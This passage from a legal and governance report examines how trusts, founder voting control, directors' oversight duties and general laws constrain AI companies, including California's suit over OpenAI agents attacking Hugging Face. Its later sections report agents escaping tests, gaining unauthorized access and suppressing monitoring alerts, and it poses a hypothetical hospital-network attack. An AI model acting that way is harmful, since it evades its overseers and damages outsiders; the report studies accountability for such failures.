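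thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That is a fair description of the four, but it's less clear that it is a criticism. The trustees' main task is to choose directors and judge whether they are doing their job, and people who have led large institutions may be better at this than researchers. They would still need expert help to tell whether a safety report was sound. The trustees could fill the vacant seat with someone who has that knowledge.

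### After the founders

The trust is likely to become more powerful as the founders leave. Once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, the Class F share begins to disappear and the Class E shares expire with it, but the trust's share has no expiry date. Class A stockholders would then choose the directors outside Class T, and the founders could no longer reliably outvote everyone else.

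At that point the board is to split into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Only about a third of the seats would come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer couldn't quickly replace the directors whom ordinary stockholders elect. Staggered terms could also slow the trustees down if the directors they elect served fixed terms too, unless the trust kept its right to remove those directors early.

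If the power to overrule the trust requires the votes of Class F and Class E, it might lapse along with them, and the trustees would then answer to almost nobody. If it passes to the Class A stockholders, investors would regain something like the failsafe that Fried and Reiter described. Either outcome could be many years away. All seven founders were still at Anthropic five years after starting it, and the most powerful AI systems may arrive before enough of them leave.

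Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share ends or passes to someone who isn't bound by the mission. It says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. But directors have so much discretion under those rules that the rules would be a poor substitute for trustees who could replace a careless director.

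### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of bodies like the trust usually worry that they will do too little. The trustees have no financial reason to pursue the mission, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to neglect it. Fried and Reiter accept this, but argue that trustees may also do too much. Investors can't replace them, and it is hard to measure whether they are benefiting humanity, so they may take drastic steps that cost investors a fortune and also set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

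Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company from Vermont with progressive politics. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that Ben & Jerry's would keep its own board, controlled by independent directors who would choose their successors. These directors could override Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity" of Ben & Jerry's. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. For about two decades, the two sides settled their disagreements in private.

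In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's license, because they thought selling ice cream there conflicted with its social mission. Boycotts of both companies followed, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. The directors and Unilever went to court against each other. Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

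The directors also lost on the issue itself. In 2022, before the old license expired, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses, so it no longer had to bear the consequences of the directors' decisions.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman's dismissal in 2023 endangered the investors and, in their view, the mission too. At Anthropic, by contrast, they expected the failsafe to deter the trustees from such a drastic step. If it didn't, investors could remove them.

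The comparison covers only three companies, and only two of them had a crisis. Fried and Reiter leave out businesses such as Bosch and Patagonia because they have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the missions of the bodies that control them fit well with profit. These exclusions are reasonable but leave too few cases to estimate how often guardians cause double trouble. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is relevant to how much weight to give his account of a bitter conflict.

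OpenAI's board is a doubtful example of guardians who pursued a mission too zealously, because most of the sworn testimony in 2026 was about Altman's honesty. Fried and Reiter say only that the board acted "apparently in part" for safety reasons, and the evidence supports little more than that.

In both crises the mission suffered largely because the guardians had too little practical power. Unilever could defeat the Ben & Jerry's directors because it controlled operations and could deal with the Israeli licensee itself. OpenAI's board had to give in because Microsoft and the employees could have left it with an empty company. With more control, the guardians in either case might have got what they wanted, even if investors were harmed. Whether that would have been good for the world depends on whether their decisions were wise, which neither company's structure guaranteed.

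A failsafe reduces the risk of a rash decision, but it also weakens the guardians when they are right. Suppose Anthropic's trustees learned that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and management wanted to release it anyway. The trustees would know they could lose their positions if they pressed too hard, so they might accept a weaker safeguard to stay in place for the next dispute. Fried and Reiter acknowledge this drawback. Their paper is mainly about the risk to investors, and they say they don't know whether society would be better off with fully protected guardians at OpenAI.

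They predicted that companies that install guardians in future would copy Anthropic's failsafe. But Anthropic itself then gave its founders a majority of the general vote and apparently a leading part in overruling the trust, so a public investor who dislikes the trustees' decisions now depends on the founders to act. Investors have little protection from double trouble if the founders agree with the trustees. If the founders disagree, the trustees face opponents who already have most of the votes and know the company far better than any outside investor.

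### Stewards with a stake in the company

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by arguing that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They understand the technology and have worked together for years. They have also made some costly choices, such as limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at cyberattacks, and not building image and video generators. On the day trading began, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

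Founder control also protects the mission from a takeover. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly refuse Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Anthropic's directors can consider the public interest when judging such an offer, and the founders can vote it down whatever the price. Without the founders' special share, investors with enough money might eventually have bought most of the votes and used the failsafe against the trust.

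Critics reply that all of this requires the public to trust seven people. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The founders' past restraint is evidence of their intentions, but it doesn't show that the trust could restrain them if they changed their minds. That restraint also required much less sacrifice than some of the choices they may face. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test would come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

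Delaying a new model could soon become very costly. Anthropic has committed itself to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering, so it could survive a short delay. A long one would be harder, because it would still owe these payments while losing customers to rivals. Amazon and Google hold stock without general votes, but each has a contract to supply Anthropic with more than $100 billion of cloud computing. Either could put pressure on Anthropic's board, as Microsoft did on OpenAI's in 2023.

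Fried and Reiter also raise a problem that even the most powerful trustees couldn't solve. If one company has guardians and its competitors don't, the competitors will take whatever profitable opportunities it gives up, and the public may gain little from its restraint. This objection is strong when a rival is about to release a similar model, but weaker when the danger comes from the company's own work, such as an AI agent that could escape during testing. A board that stops such a test prevents harm even if no other company does the same.

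## What constrains leaders of AI companies whose charters state no public mission?

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX build AI models in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic, but no foundation or trust chooses their directors to protect a mission. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and SpaceX took over Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Founders hold most of the votes at all three companies. Other stockholders can't outvote the founders, but they can sue if directors ignored a grave risk or the company misled investors. Suing is much harder at SpaceX, a Texas corporation, than at Alphabet and Meta, which have long been Delaware corporations.

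### Founders with most of the votes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none at the annual meeting, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). By the share counts in Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), Class B makes up 7 percent of the stock and has 59 percent of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52 percent of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a stockholder proposal to end the arrangement. They could therefore defeat a proposal to stop an AI project even if every other stockholder voted for it.

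Stockholders can at least put proposals to a vote. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* asked the company to add AI oversight to its board's formal responsibilities. All ten stockholder proposals at the June 2026 meeting failed. Most such proposals are only requests, so a board could lawfully ignore even one that passed.

A lawsuit may have achieved more. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to set up a risk and compliance committee to settle a suit in which stockholders blamed its leaders for antitrust violations. Its board created a Risk & Compliance Committee that October, as Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* (2026) notes.

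At Meta, the founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than 61 percent of the votes, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. A shareholder vote can still embarrass him. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that campaigns on social issues and supported a 2025 human rights proposal, says the proposal won more than 46 percent of the votes excluding Zuckerberg's. The 2026 ballot included a proposal on oversight of Meta's use of data for AI, according to Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* (2026), but it could not pass without his support.

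According to Boardroom Alpha, Meta says that its share structure lets it plan for the long term and that a lead independent director and independent committees provide oversight. A founder whom investors can't dismiss is free either to delay a dangerous model or to release it, and the independent directors keep their seats only while he votes for them.

### How xAI lost its public purpose

xAI began in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". It ended that status in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It nonetheless claimed the status in court after suing OpenAI that November, most recently in May 2025, before the change became public knowledge. A commitment whose disappearance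 outsiders could overlook for a year probably had little effect on how Musk ran the company.

xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought the combined company the following February. Since then, SpaceX's documents have determined who controls xAI. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 at $135 each and raised $75 billion, according to National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

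SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82 percent. He holds most of the Class B stock, which carries ten votes a share and whose holders alone elect 51 percent of the board. Only Class B holders can remove him as director, chairman or chief executive, so in practice he can't be removed without his consent.

Stockholders who want a vote on AI safety must have held 3 percent of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for six months. They must also solicit holders of at least 67 percent of the voting power. Stockholders other than Musk together have about 18 percent of that power, so they would have to ask Musk for support.

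Musk's pay gives him a reason to expand quickly. One award of 300 million shares, which replaced an earlier grant from xAI, depends on SpaceX's market value and on building enormous data centers in space.

The Standard's *SpaceX IPO gives Musk sweeping power and curbs shareholder rights* quotes Bruce Herbert, a wealth manager who had challenged Musk at Tesla, on the offering's terms: "It closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door simultaneously." The law professor Ann Lipton explained in the same report that most fund managers could hardly stay away from such a large company, because they would seem to be failing if its shares soared without them. This weakens the pressure investors might otherwise have applied by refusing the terms or paying less for the shares.

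### The duty of oversight

Under Delaware law, directors can breach their duty of loyalty by failing to watch over the company. This duty of oversight comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health care company whose employees had made illegal payments to doctors. Stockholders can win such a case by showing that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious risks, or that they had a system but consciously ignored its warnings. Either way, stockholders must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job, and even serious carelessness is not enough.

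For two decades these suits almost always failed at the start. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received repeated warnings about hygiene, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and held that directors must at least try to monitor such a risk.

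The Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and stockholders claimed that the directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company.

In 2023 the same court held that officers, too, have a duty of oversight. They must watch for serious problems in their own area and report them upward. The case concerned a head of human resources at McDonald's who was accused of ignoring sexual harassment. At an AI company, the head of research would presumably have to report signs that a model was dangerous, and the chief executive would have to watch for serious problems across the whole company.

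### A board that never hears about dangerous models

Suppose an AI developer's agents escape from a test and damage a hospital network, and the company pays $2 billion to settle the hospital's claims. For months beforehand, engineers had seen the agents probe outside systems. No one was required to report such behavior to the board, and two years of board minutes contain no record of it.

A stockholder would have a serious case because the facts resemble those at Blue Bell, where the board also had no way to learn of the danger from managers who knew about it. A research chief who had seen the engineers' reports and kept quiet could face a claim under the McDonald's ruling.

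The stockholder's case would be much weaker if the board had a safety committee that met every quarter, because the stockholder would then have to show that the directors knew about the escapes and deliberately did nothing. If the directors had read the engineers' reports, asked for better controls and let the tests continue, they would probably win, because a poor response in good faith is not a breach. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* describes the duty as one that "requires attention without specifying conclusions". Fan and Nguyen want legislators to require a board-level safety committee at AI start-ups, which would at least make someone on the board responsible for asking about safety.

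The stockholder would also have to persuade the court that AI safety is mission critical. That should be easy at a company that only makes AI models. Alphabet could argue that it earns most of its money from advertising, and SpaceX could argue that it launches rockets and runs satellites. A judge might reject that argument from a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on AI, but *Marchand* doesn't settle the question.

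*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that verdicts for injured users will help settle whether danger to users is a vital risk for a company. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features that had harmed a teenager. Directors who know of such a verdict can't easily dismiss danger to users as an ordinary business risk. But the amounts were small, $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube, so it may take many more verdicts before a court considers the risk vital to either company.

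Any damages in an oversight suit go to the company. In the example, stockholders could try to recover the $2 billion that the company paid. If the hospital and its patients had lost $10 billion, the suit could not recover the other $8 billion. Strine (2025), who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that investors often keep their gains from companies that never fully pay for the harm they cause. He points to tobacco, asbestos and opioids, and rejects the idea that stockholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everyone else.

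The gap narrows when harm to outsiders costs the company money. Meta's stock fell 8 percent after verdicts over harm to young users, according to ICCR (2026). In March 2026, a Delaware court ruled that Meta's insurers do not have to defend it against child safety claims. Directors have more reason to ask about such costs when the company may have to pay them itself.

### Why a statute makes the duty stronger

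Delaware courts give directors wide freedom to take business risks. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of an oversight suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on risky mortgages, because failing to foresee a bad investment is not bad faith. Directors of an AI company could similarly argue that releasing a model that did more harm than they expected was a business risk.

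These companies' leaders are not free to break the law. "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," Strine wrote as a judge in a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company with a long record of safety violations. Directors who knowingly cause a company to break the law breach their duty of loyalty, even if they sincerely believe that stockholders will profit.

If a statute required a six-month safety test and set a $1 million fine for skipping it, a board could not lawfully choose to skip the test and pay the fine, even if its model would earn $1 billion in those six months. Directors who knowingly did so could owe the company the fine and any other losses the violation caused. The AI statutes of 2025 and 2026 can therefore expose directors to personal liability even where they fine only the company.

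Meta's leaders have faced a claim of this kind. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, came under a federal order to protect users' privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. Stockholders sued Zuckerberg and other leaders in Delaware for knowingly letting the company break it. The defendants settled on the second day of trial, in July 2025, and later agreed to pay $190 million. The settlement did not establish whether they had breached their duties. $190 million is a large sum for an oversight case, though, and the stockholders would have had a much weaker claim without the 2012 order.

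### What companies tell investors

Federal securities law applies to a company wherever it incorporates. Under the main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, investors can sue if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important and they lost money as a result. The rule also covers private companies that sell shares. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and federal prosecutors brought fraud cases over Nate, a shopping app that had raised $42 million. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* recounts that the app's supposed AI was largely contract workers filling orders by hand.

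Courts treat checkable claims differently from vague praise. General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise, said that its cars took the human "out of the loop", although remote operators were stepping in every four to five miles. A judge let investors sue over that statement but not over the phrase "fully driverless". In December 2025, an appeals court agreed that Tesla's description of its technology as "absurdly safe" was too vague to support a suit.

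An AI developer that tells investors it tests every model for hacking skills before release could be liable if it skips a test, but it risks very little by merely calling safety "paramount", so company lawyers have a reason to avoid precise promises. Meta's entire warning to investors about AI in 2025 was one sentence saying that its AI projects might not succeed. Microsoft publishes far more about safety, but mostly in a voluntary report that its chief executive doesn't have to certify. Such reports can still lead to fraud claims if they mislead investors.

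The best-known recent suits concern AI that did less than promised. In *Tucker v. Apple*, filed in 2025, investors blame the company for announcing new features for its assistant Siri in June 2024 and delaying them the following March. The presentation links this to a fall of about $900 billion in Apple's market value. In December 2024, Cerence, which makes voice assistants for cars, agreed to pay $30 million for overstating how widely customers had adopted its product. Investors could use the same law after a safety failure, but only if the company had misled them and the share price fell when the truth came out. They could not use it against a company that had openly admitted it did no safety tests, because that company would not have misled them.

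### Moving to a friendlier state

A company can choose which state's law governs its directors, so states compete for incorporations and the fees they bring. In January 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery struck down Musk's 2018 pay package at Tesla, in a suit brought by a shareholder who had owned nine shares. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas about two weeks later, and Tesla soon did the same. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay package in December 2025 and awarded the plaintiff one dollar.

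In March 2025, Delaware's legislature tried to discourage more companies from reincorporating elsewhere. It protected most deals between a company and its controlling stockholder from challenge if either independent directors or disinterested stockholders, by majority vote, approved them under fair procedures. It also changed the law so that stockholders can normally demand only formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. A stockholder could still use minutes to show that a board had never discussed dangerous models. But it would be harder to show that officers had hidden a warning, because the evidence would probably be in emails.

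Texas law is more protective of directors. It presumes that they acted in good faith and on an informed basis, and a plaintiff must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. Nevada, where xAI incorporated, has a similar rule. A board that never asked about dangerous models might escape liability in either state. But directors can still be liable for knowingly breaking the law, so AI statutes may matter more to SpaceX's directors than the duty of oversight does.

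Texas also lets a listed company require stockholders to own up to 3 percent of its shares before they sue on its behalf. SpaceX chose the maximum, which is about $53 billion of stock, or about 70 percent of what it raised in the offering. Even very large investors would probably have to sue together to reach that threshold. A federal court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company.

SpaceX's bylaws send most other disputes with stockholders to the Texas Business Court, without juries or class actions, in which many investors sue together. Claims that court can't hear go to private arbitration. These would include federal fraud claims under Rule 10b-5, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. In September 2025, the SEC made arbitration terms easier to adopt by no longer treating them as a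 reason to delay a stock offering, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New Shareholder Arbitration Policy* (2026) explains.

The ban on class actions may matter more than arbitration itself. If SpaceX lied about a safety test and an investor lost $5,000 as a result, it would make no sense for that investor to spend $100,000 proving it alone. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that pursuing a small claim could cost more than it recovers, and that courts may refuse to enforce some of the rules. Federal law strongly supports bans on class actions in arbitration, but it's less clear that a company can ban them in court. Lawyers interviewed in Jarvis's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026) expect a challenge and think the plan could backfire if thousands of investors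 file separate arbitrations.

Supporters of these limits argue that many stockholder suits are wasteful because lawyers bring them for the fees and the company's own stockholders bear much of the cost. The Tesla case supports part of this argument, because someone with nine shares put at risk a pay package that Tesla's stockholders had approved twice. But a minimum stake far below $53 billion could screen out people with almost nothing to lose. At a listed Delaware public benefit corporation, for example, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over how directors balance profit and the public interest.

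*Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important Corporate Document*, a newsletter post by Amuse on X that defends founder control, says critics must explain why a design that produced Google would fail at SpaceX. The comparison leaves out an important difference. Google's founders control the votes, but an Alphabet stockholder with a single share can still ask a Delaware court to hold directors to their duties.

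Strine fears that whole countries will compete in this way by offering to protect AI companies' investors and managers from responsibility. He proposes that courts follow the chain of ownership upward until they find a company with enough money to pay for the harm. A move to Texas or Nevada changes the rules between SpaceX and its stockholders, but it does not protect the company from claims by outsiders. A hospital damaged by one of SpaceX's AI agents could still sue under the ordinary law of the state where the harm occurred.

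## Can general laws written before AI govern how frontier models are developed?

People outside an AI company can take it to court even if they have no rights under its charter. General laws against nuisance, misleading business practices, negligence and hacking cover AI developers as they cover paint makers and hotel chains. On November 16, 2026, California used two of these laws to sue OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, so the case may show whether old laws can govern AI development or only make companies pay for the damage.

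### What California alleges

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. No court has ruled on any of its allegations.

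OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the state, the company broke its internal policies and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it realized it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

KQED explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could accurately measure the models' hacking ability. That is a sensible reason, but without the filters, outsiders' safety depended on the test environment and the people watching it.

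The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, calls the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some of the incidents sound serious. The state says agents got into foreign government databases that held health information and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI. But the total doesn't distinguish an agent that attacks a stranger from one that briefly disobeys instructions on a company server, which is much less dangerous.

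California wants injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, these would probably require monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to pay penalties, return money it gained unfairly and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out his company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

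He has a point about the other labs. Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) lists incidents that include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which press accounts attribute to an Anthropic model. But a company is not excused because the rest of its industry has the same problem. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tug operators didn't supply radios either.

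### Is unsafe testing a public nuisance?

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that harms people's health or interferes with their use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. California must prove that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it.

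Courts decide whether conduct is unreasonable partly by weighing its harm against its social value. OpenAI can argue that tests like this one protect the public, because nobody can prepare for a model's hacking skills without measuring them. The state can accept this argument and still win, because it objects only to unsafe testing.

The state may have more trouble showing that a considerable number of people suffered. The July attack hit one company, though many developers rely on it. The state argues that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time, but a judge may decide that a possible future injury, even to everyone, does not count as a present one. OpenAI can also say that it has fixed the problem, which would leave the court with nothing to stop. Bonta counters that OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring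 alerts.

California courts have used nuisance law against whole industries before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, but the suit had taken 19 years, long enough for OpenAI to replace its models dozens of times.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2021, throwing out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. It held that the state's nuisance law did not cover the marketing of a lawful product, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills after it sold them. The decision doesn't bind California courts, and OpenAI is in a weaker position on control because its agents were running on its own systems, in its own test, when they attacked.

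### Did OpenAI compete unfairly?

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state needs to prove only one of the three. Despite the law's name, the victim doesn't have to be a competitor.

To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. OpenAI will probably argue that its statements were too vague to be false, as companies do when investors sue them, or that the way it ran its experiments wasn't why customers chose ChatGPT.

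This part of the case gives the public some power over internal policies, which outsiders ordinarily can't enforce. California can't sue OpenAI merely for breaking its own policy, but it can seek penalties if the company told people it was following the policy when it wasn't. A cautious company could respond by making fewer public claims about its policies, just as it could make fewer promises to investors.

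Staying silent is less likely to protect a company from the ban on unfair practices. But California's courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the victims are consumers. Some weigh the harm against the benefits, while others ask whether the practice offends a policy the legislature has declared. OpenAI might also argue that the legislature considered the dangers of frontier AI when it passed a law on the subject, so a judge should not add further duties. In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), California's Supreme Court limited that defense to cases where another law actually bars the claim or clearly permits the conduct.

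The state has asked for $2,500 per violation from each defendant: OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation and others it has yet to name. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. But judges can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on about 240,000 deceptive communications. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

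Unlike the state, the nonprofits can sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, a requirement for private plaintiffs since 2004. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to fight the practice, so the nonprofits may have standing. The nonprofits, which write that the five companies "must be stopped", still have to persuade a judge to control the companies' research because of dangers that are mostly in the future.

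### Why not the memorandum or the AI statute?

The complaint's caption cites only the UCL, which goes back to 1933, and a section on public nuisances from the Civil Code of 1872. Its opening pages don't mention OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California or the state's own law on frontier AI, although these might seem more natural grounds for a suit.

The state could still use the AI statute through the UCL's ban on unlawful practices, which lets a plaintiff base a claim on violations of other laws. The memorandum would be harder to use this way because breaking a contract does not ordinarily make a business practice unlawful.

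The choice suggests that the older laws were better suited to a failure during testing. The memorandum sets no fines, and the safety clause in OpenAI's charter depends on what directors had in mind. Under the UCL, the state can seek penalties without showing what anyone at OpenAI was thinking. California could also bring the same claims against a developer that never signed an agreement with it.

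### Getting the evidence

Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state complains that it received little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents and let lawyers question its staff. That access may prove as valuable as the penalties, but OpenAI can contest each demand, and the answers could arrive long after the company has retired the models involved.

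Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI his own subpoena in August, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the 17-page subpoena cites no federal law and no law on data breaches. It does ask about every other intrusion by an OpenAI model, and it requests the names of employees who raised safety concerns. Those employees probably know more about the risks than any outsider, but some may hesitate to put the next warning in writing if they expect a state to try to identify them.

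### Negligence and defective products

Other states have sued OpenAI over what ChatGPT does to its users. Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026, on ten counts that include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) notes that they filed separately but share lawyers and long passages of text. These states say that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

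To win a negligence case, a plaintiff must show that the company owed them a duty of care and injured them by failing to take reasonable care. One traditional test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a secure test environment costs $10 million and removes a 1 percent chance that an agent will do $2 billion of damage. The expected harm is $20 million, so a company that refuses to pay for the environment is careless by this test.

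Product liability can be easier to prove, because a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. It traditionally covers physical goods, so the outcome depends largely on whether a chatbot counts as a product or a service. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* describes this as the most consequential part of Florida's case. In May 2025, in a case brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, but only insofar as the claims concerned the app's design and not the ideas in its conversations. That was an early ruling by one trial judge, so other courts may disagree.

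Causation is another obstacle in these cases. A company can argue that illness led to a user's suicide, or that a gunman would have killed without a chatbot's help. Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting on a somewhat different theory, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to people who had never used its product.

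Florida has also sued Sam Altman personally for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". Running a company does not alone make someone liable for the company's wrongs, so Florida will generally have to show that Altman took part in the conduct or directed it. If it does, it could recover money from Altman himself, which it cannot do through its claims against OpenAI.

Most of these suits concern products already on the market. If an agent escapes during development, its victims may be strangers who lose money but suffer no injury or property damage, and people in that position often cannot recover their losses under negligence law. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses lost customers because thousands of residents had moved away. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the businesses could not sue the gas company for negligence to recover these losses. By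 the same logic, shops that lost a day's sales because an AI agent had disabled a payment network might have to bear the loss themselves.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices across most of the economy. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers.

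The FTC has used these powers on computer security before. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it proceed against the hotel group Wyndham, after hackers stole the payment details of hundreds of thousands of guests. The agency did not need a law specific to hotel computers. An AI developer that contains its agents poorly might face a similar claim, though the FTC would have to show harm to consumers.

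But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offense, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its usual way of winning money for victims directly in court. It has much more power once a company is under an order, because breaking the order can be very expensive, as Facebook found with its privacy order.

The agency's orders also have to say exactly what a company must do. In 2018 another appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' data. The order told LabMD to adopt a "reasonably designed" security program, which the judges found too vague to enforce. An order to test AI models in a "reasonably secure" environment would be open to the same objection. A better order might require OpenAI to cut its test systems off from the internet, or to stop a test within an hour of a specified alarm. Neither the FTC Act nor California's UCL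 contains such rules, so someone has to work them out.

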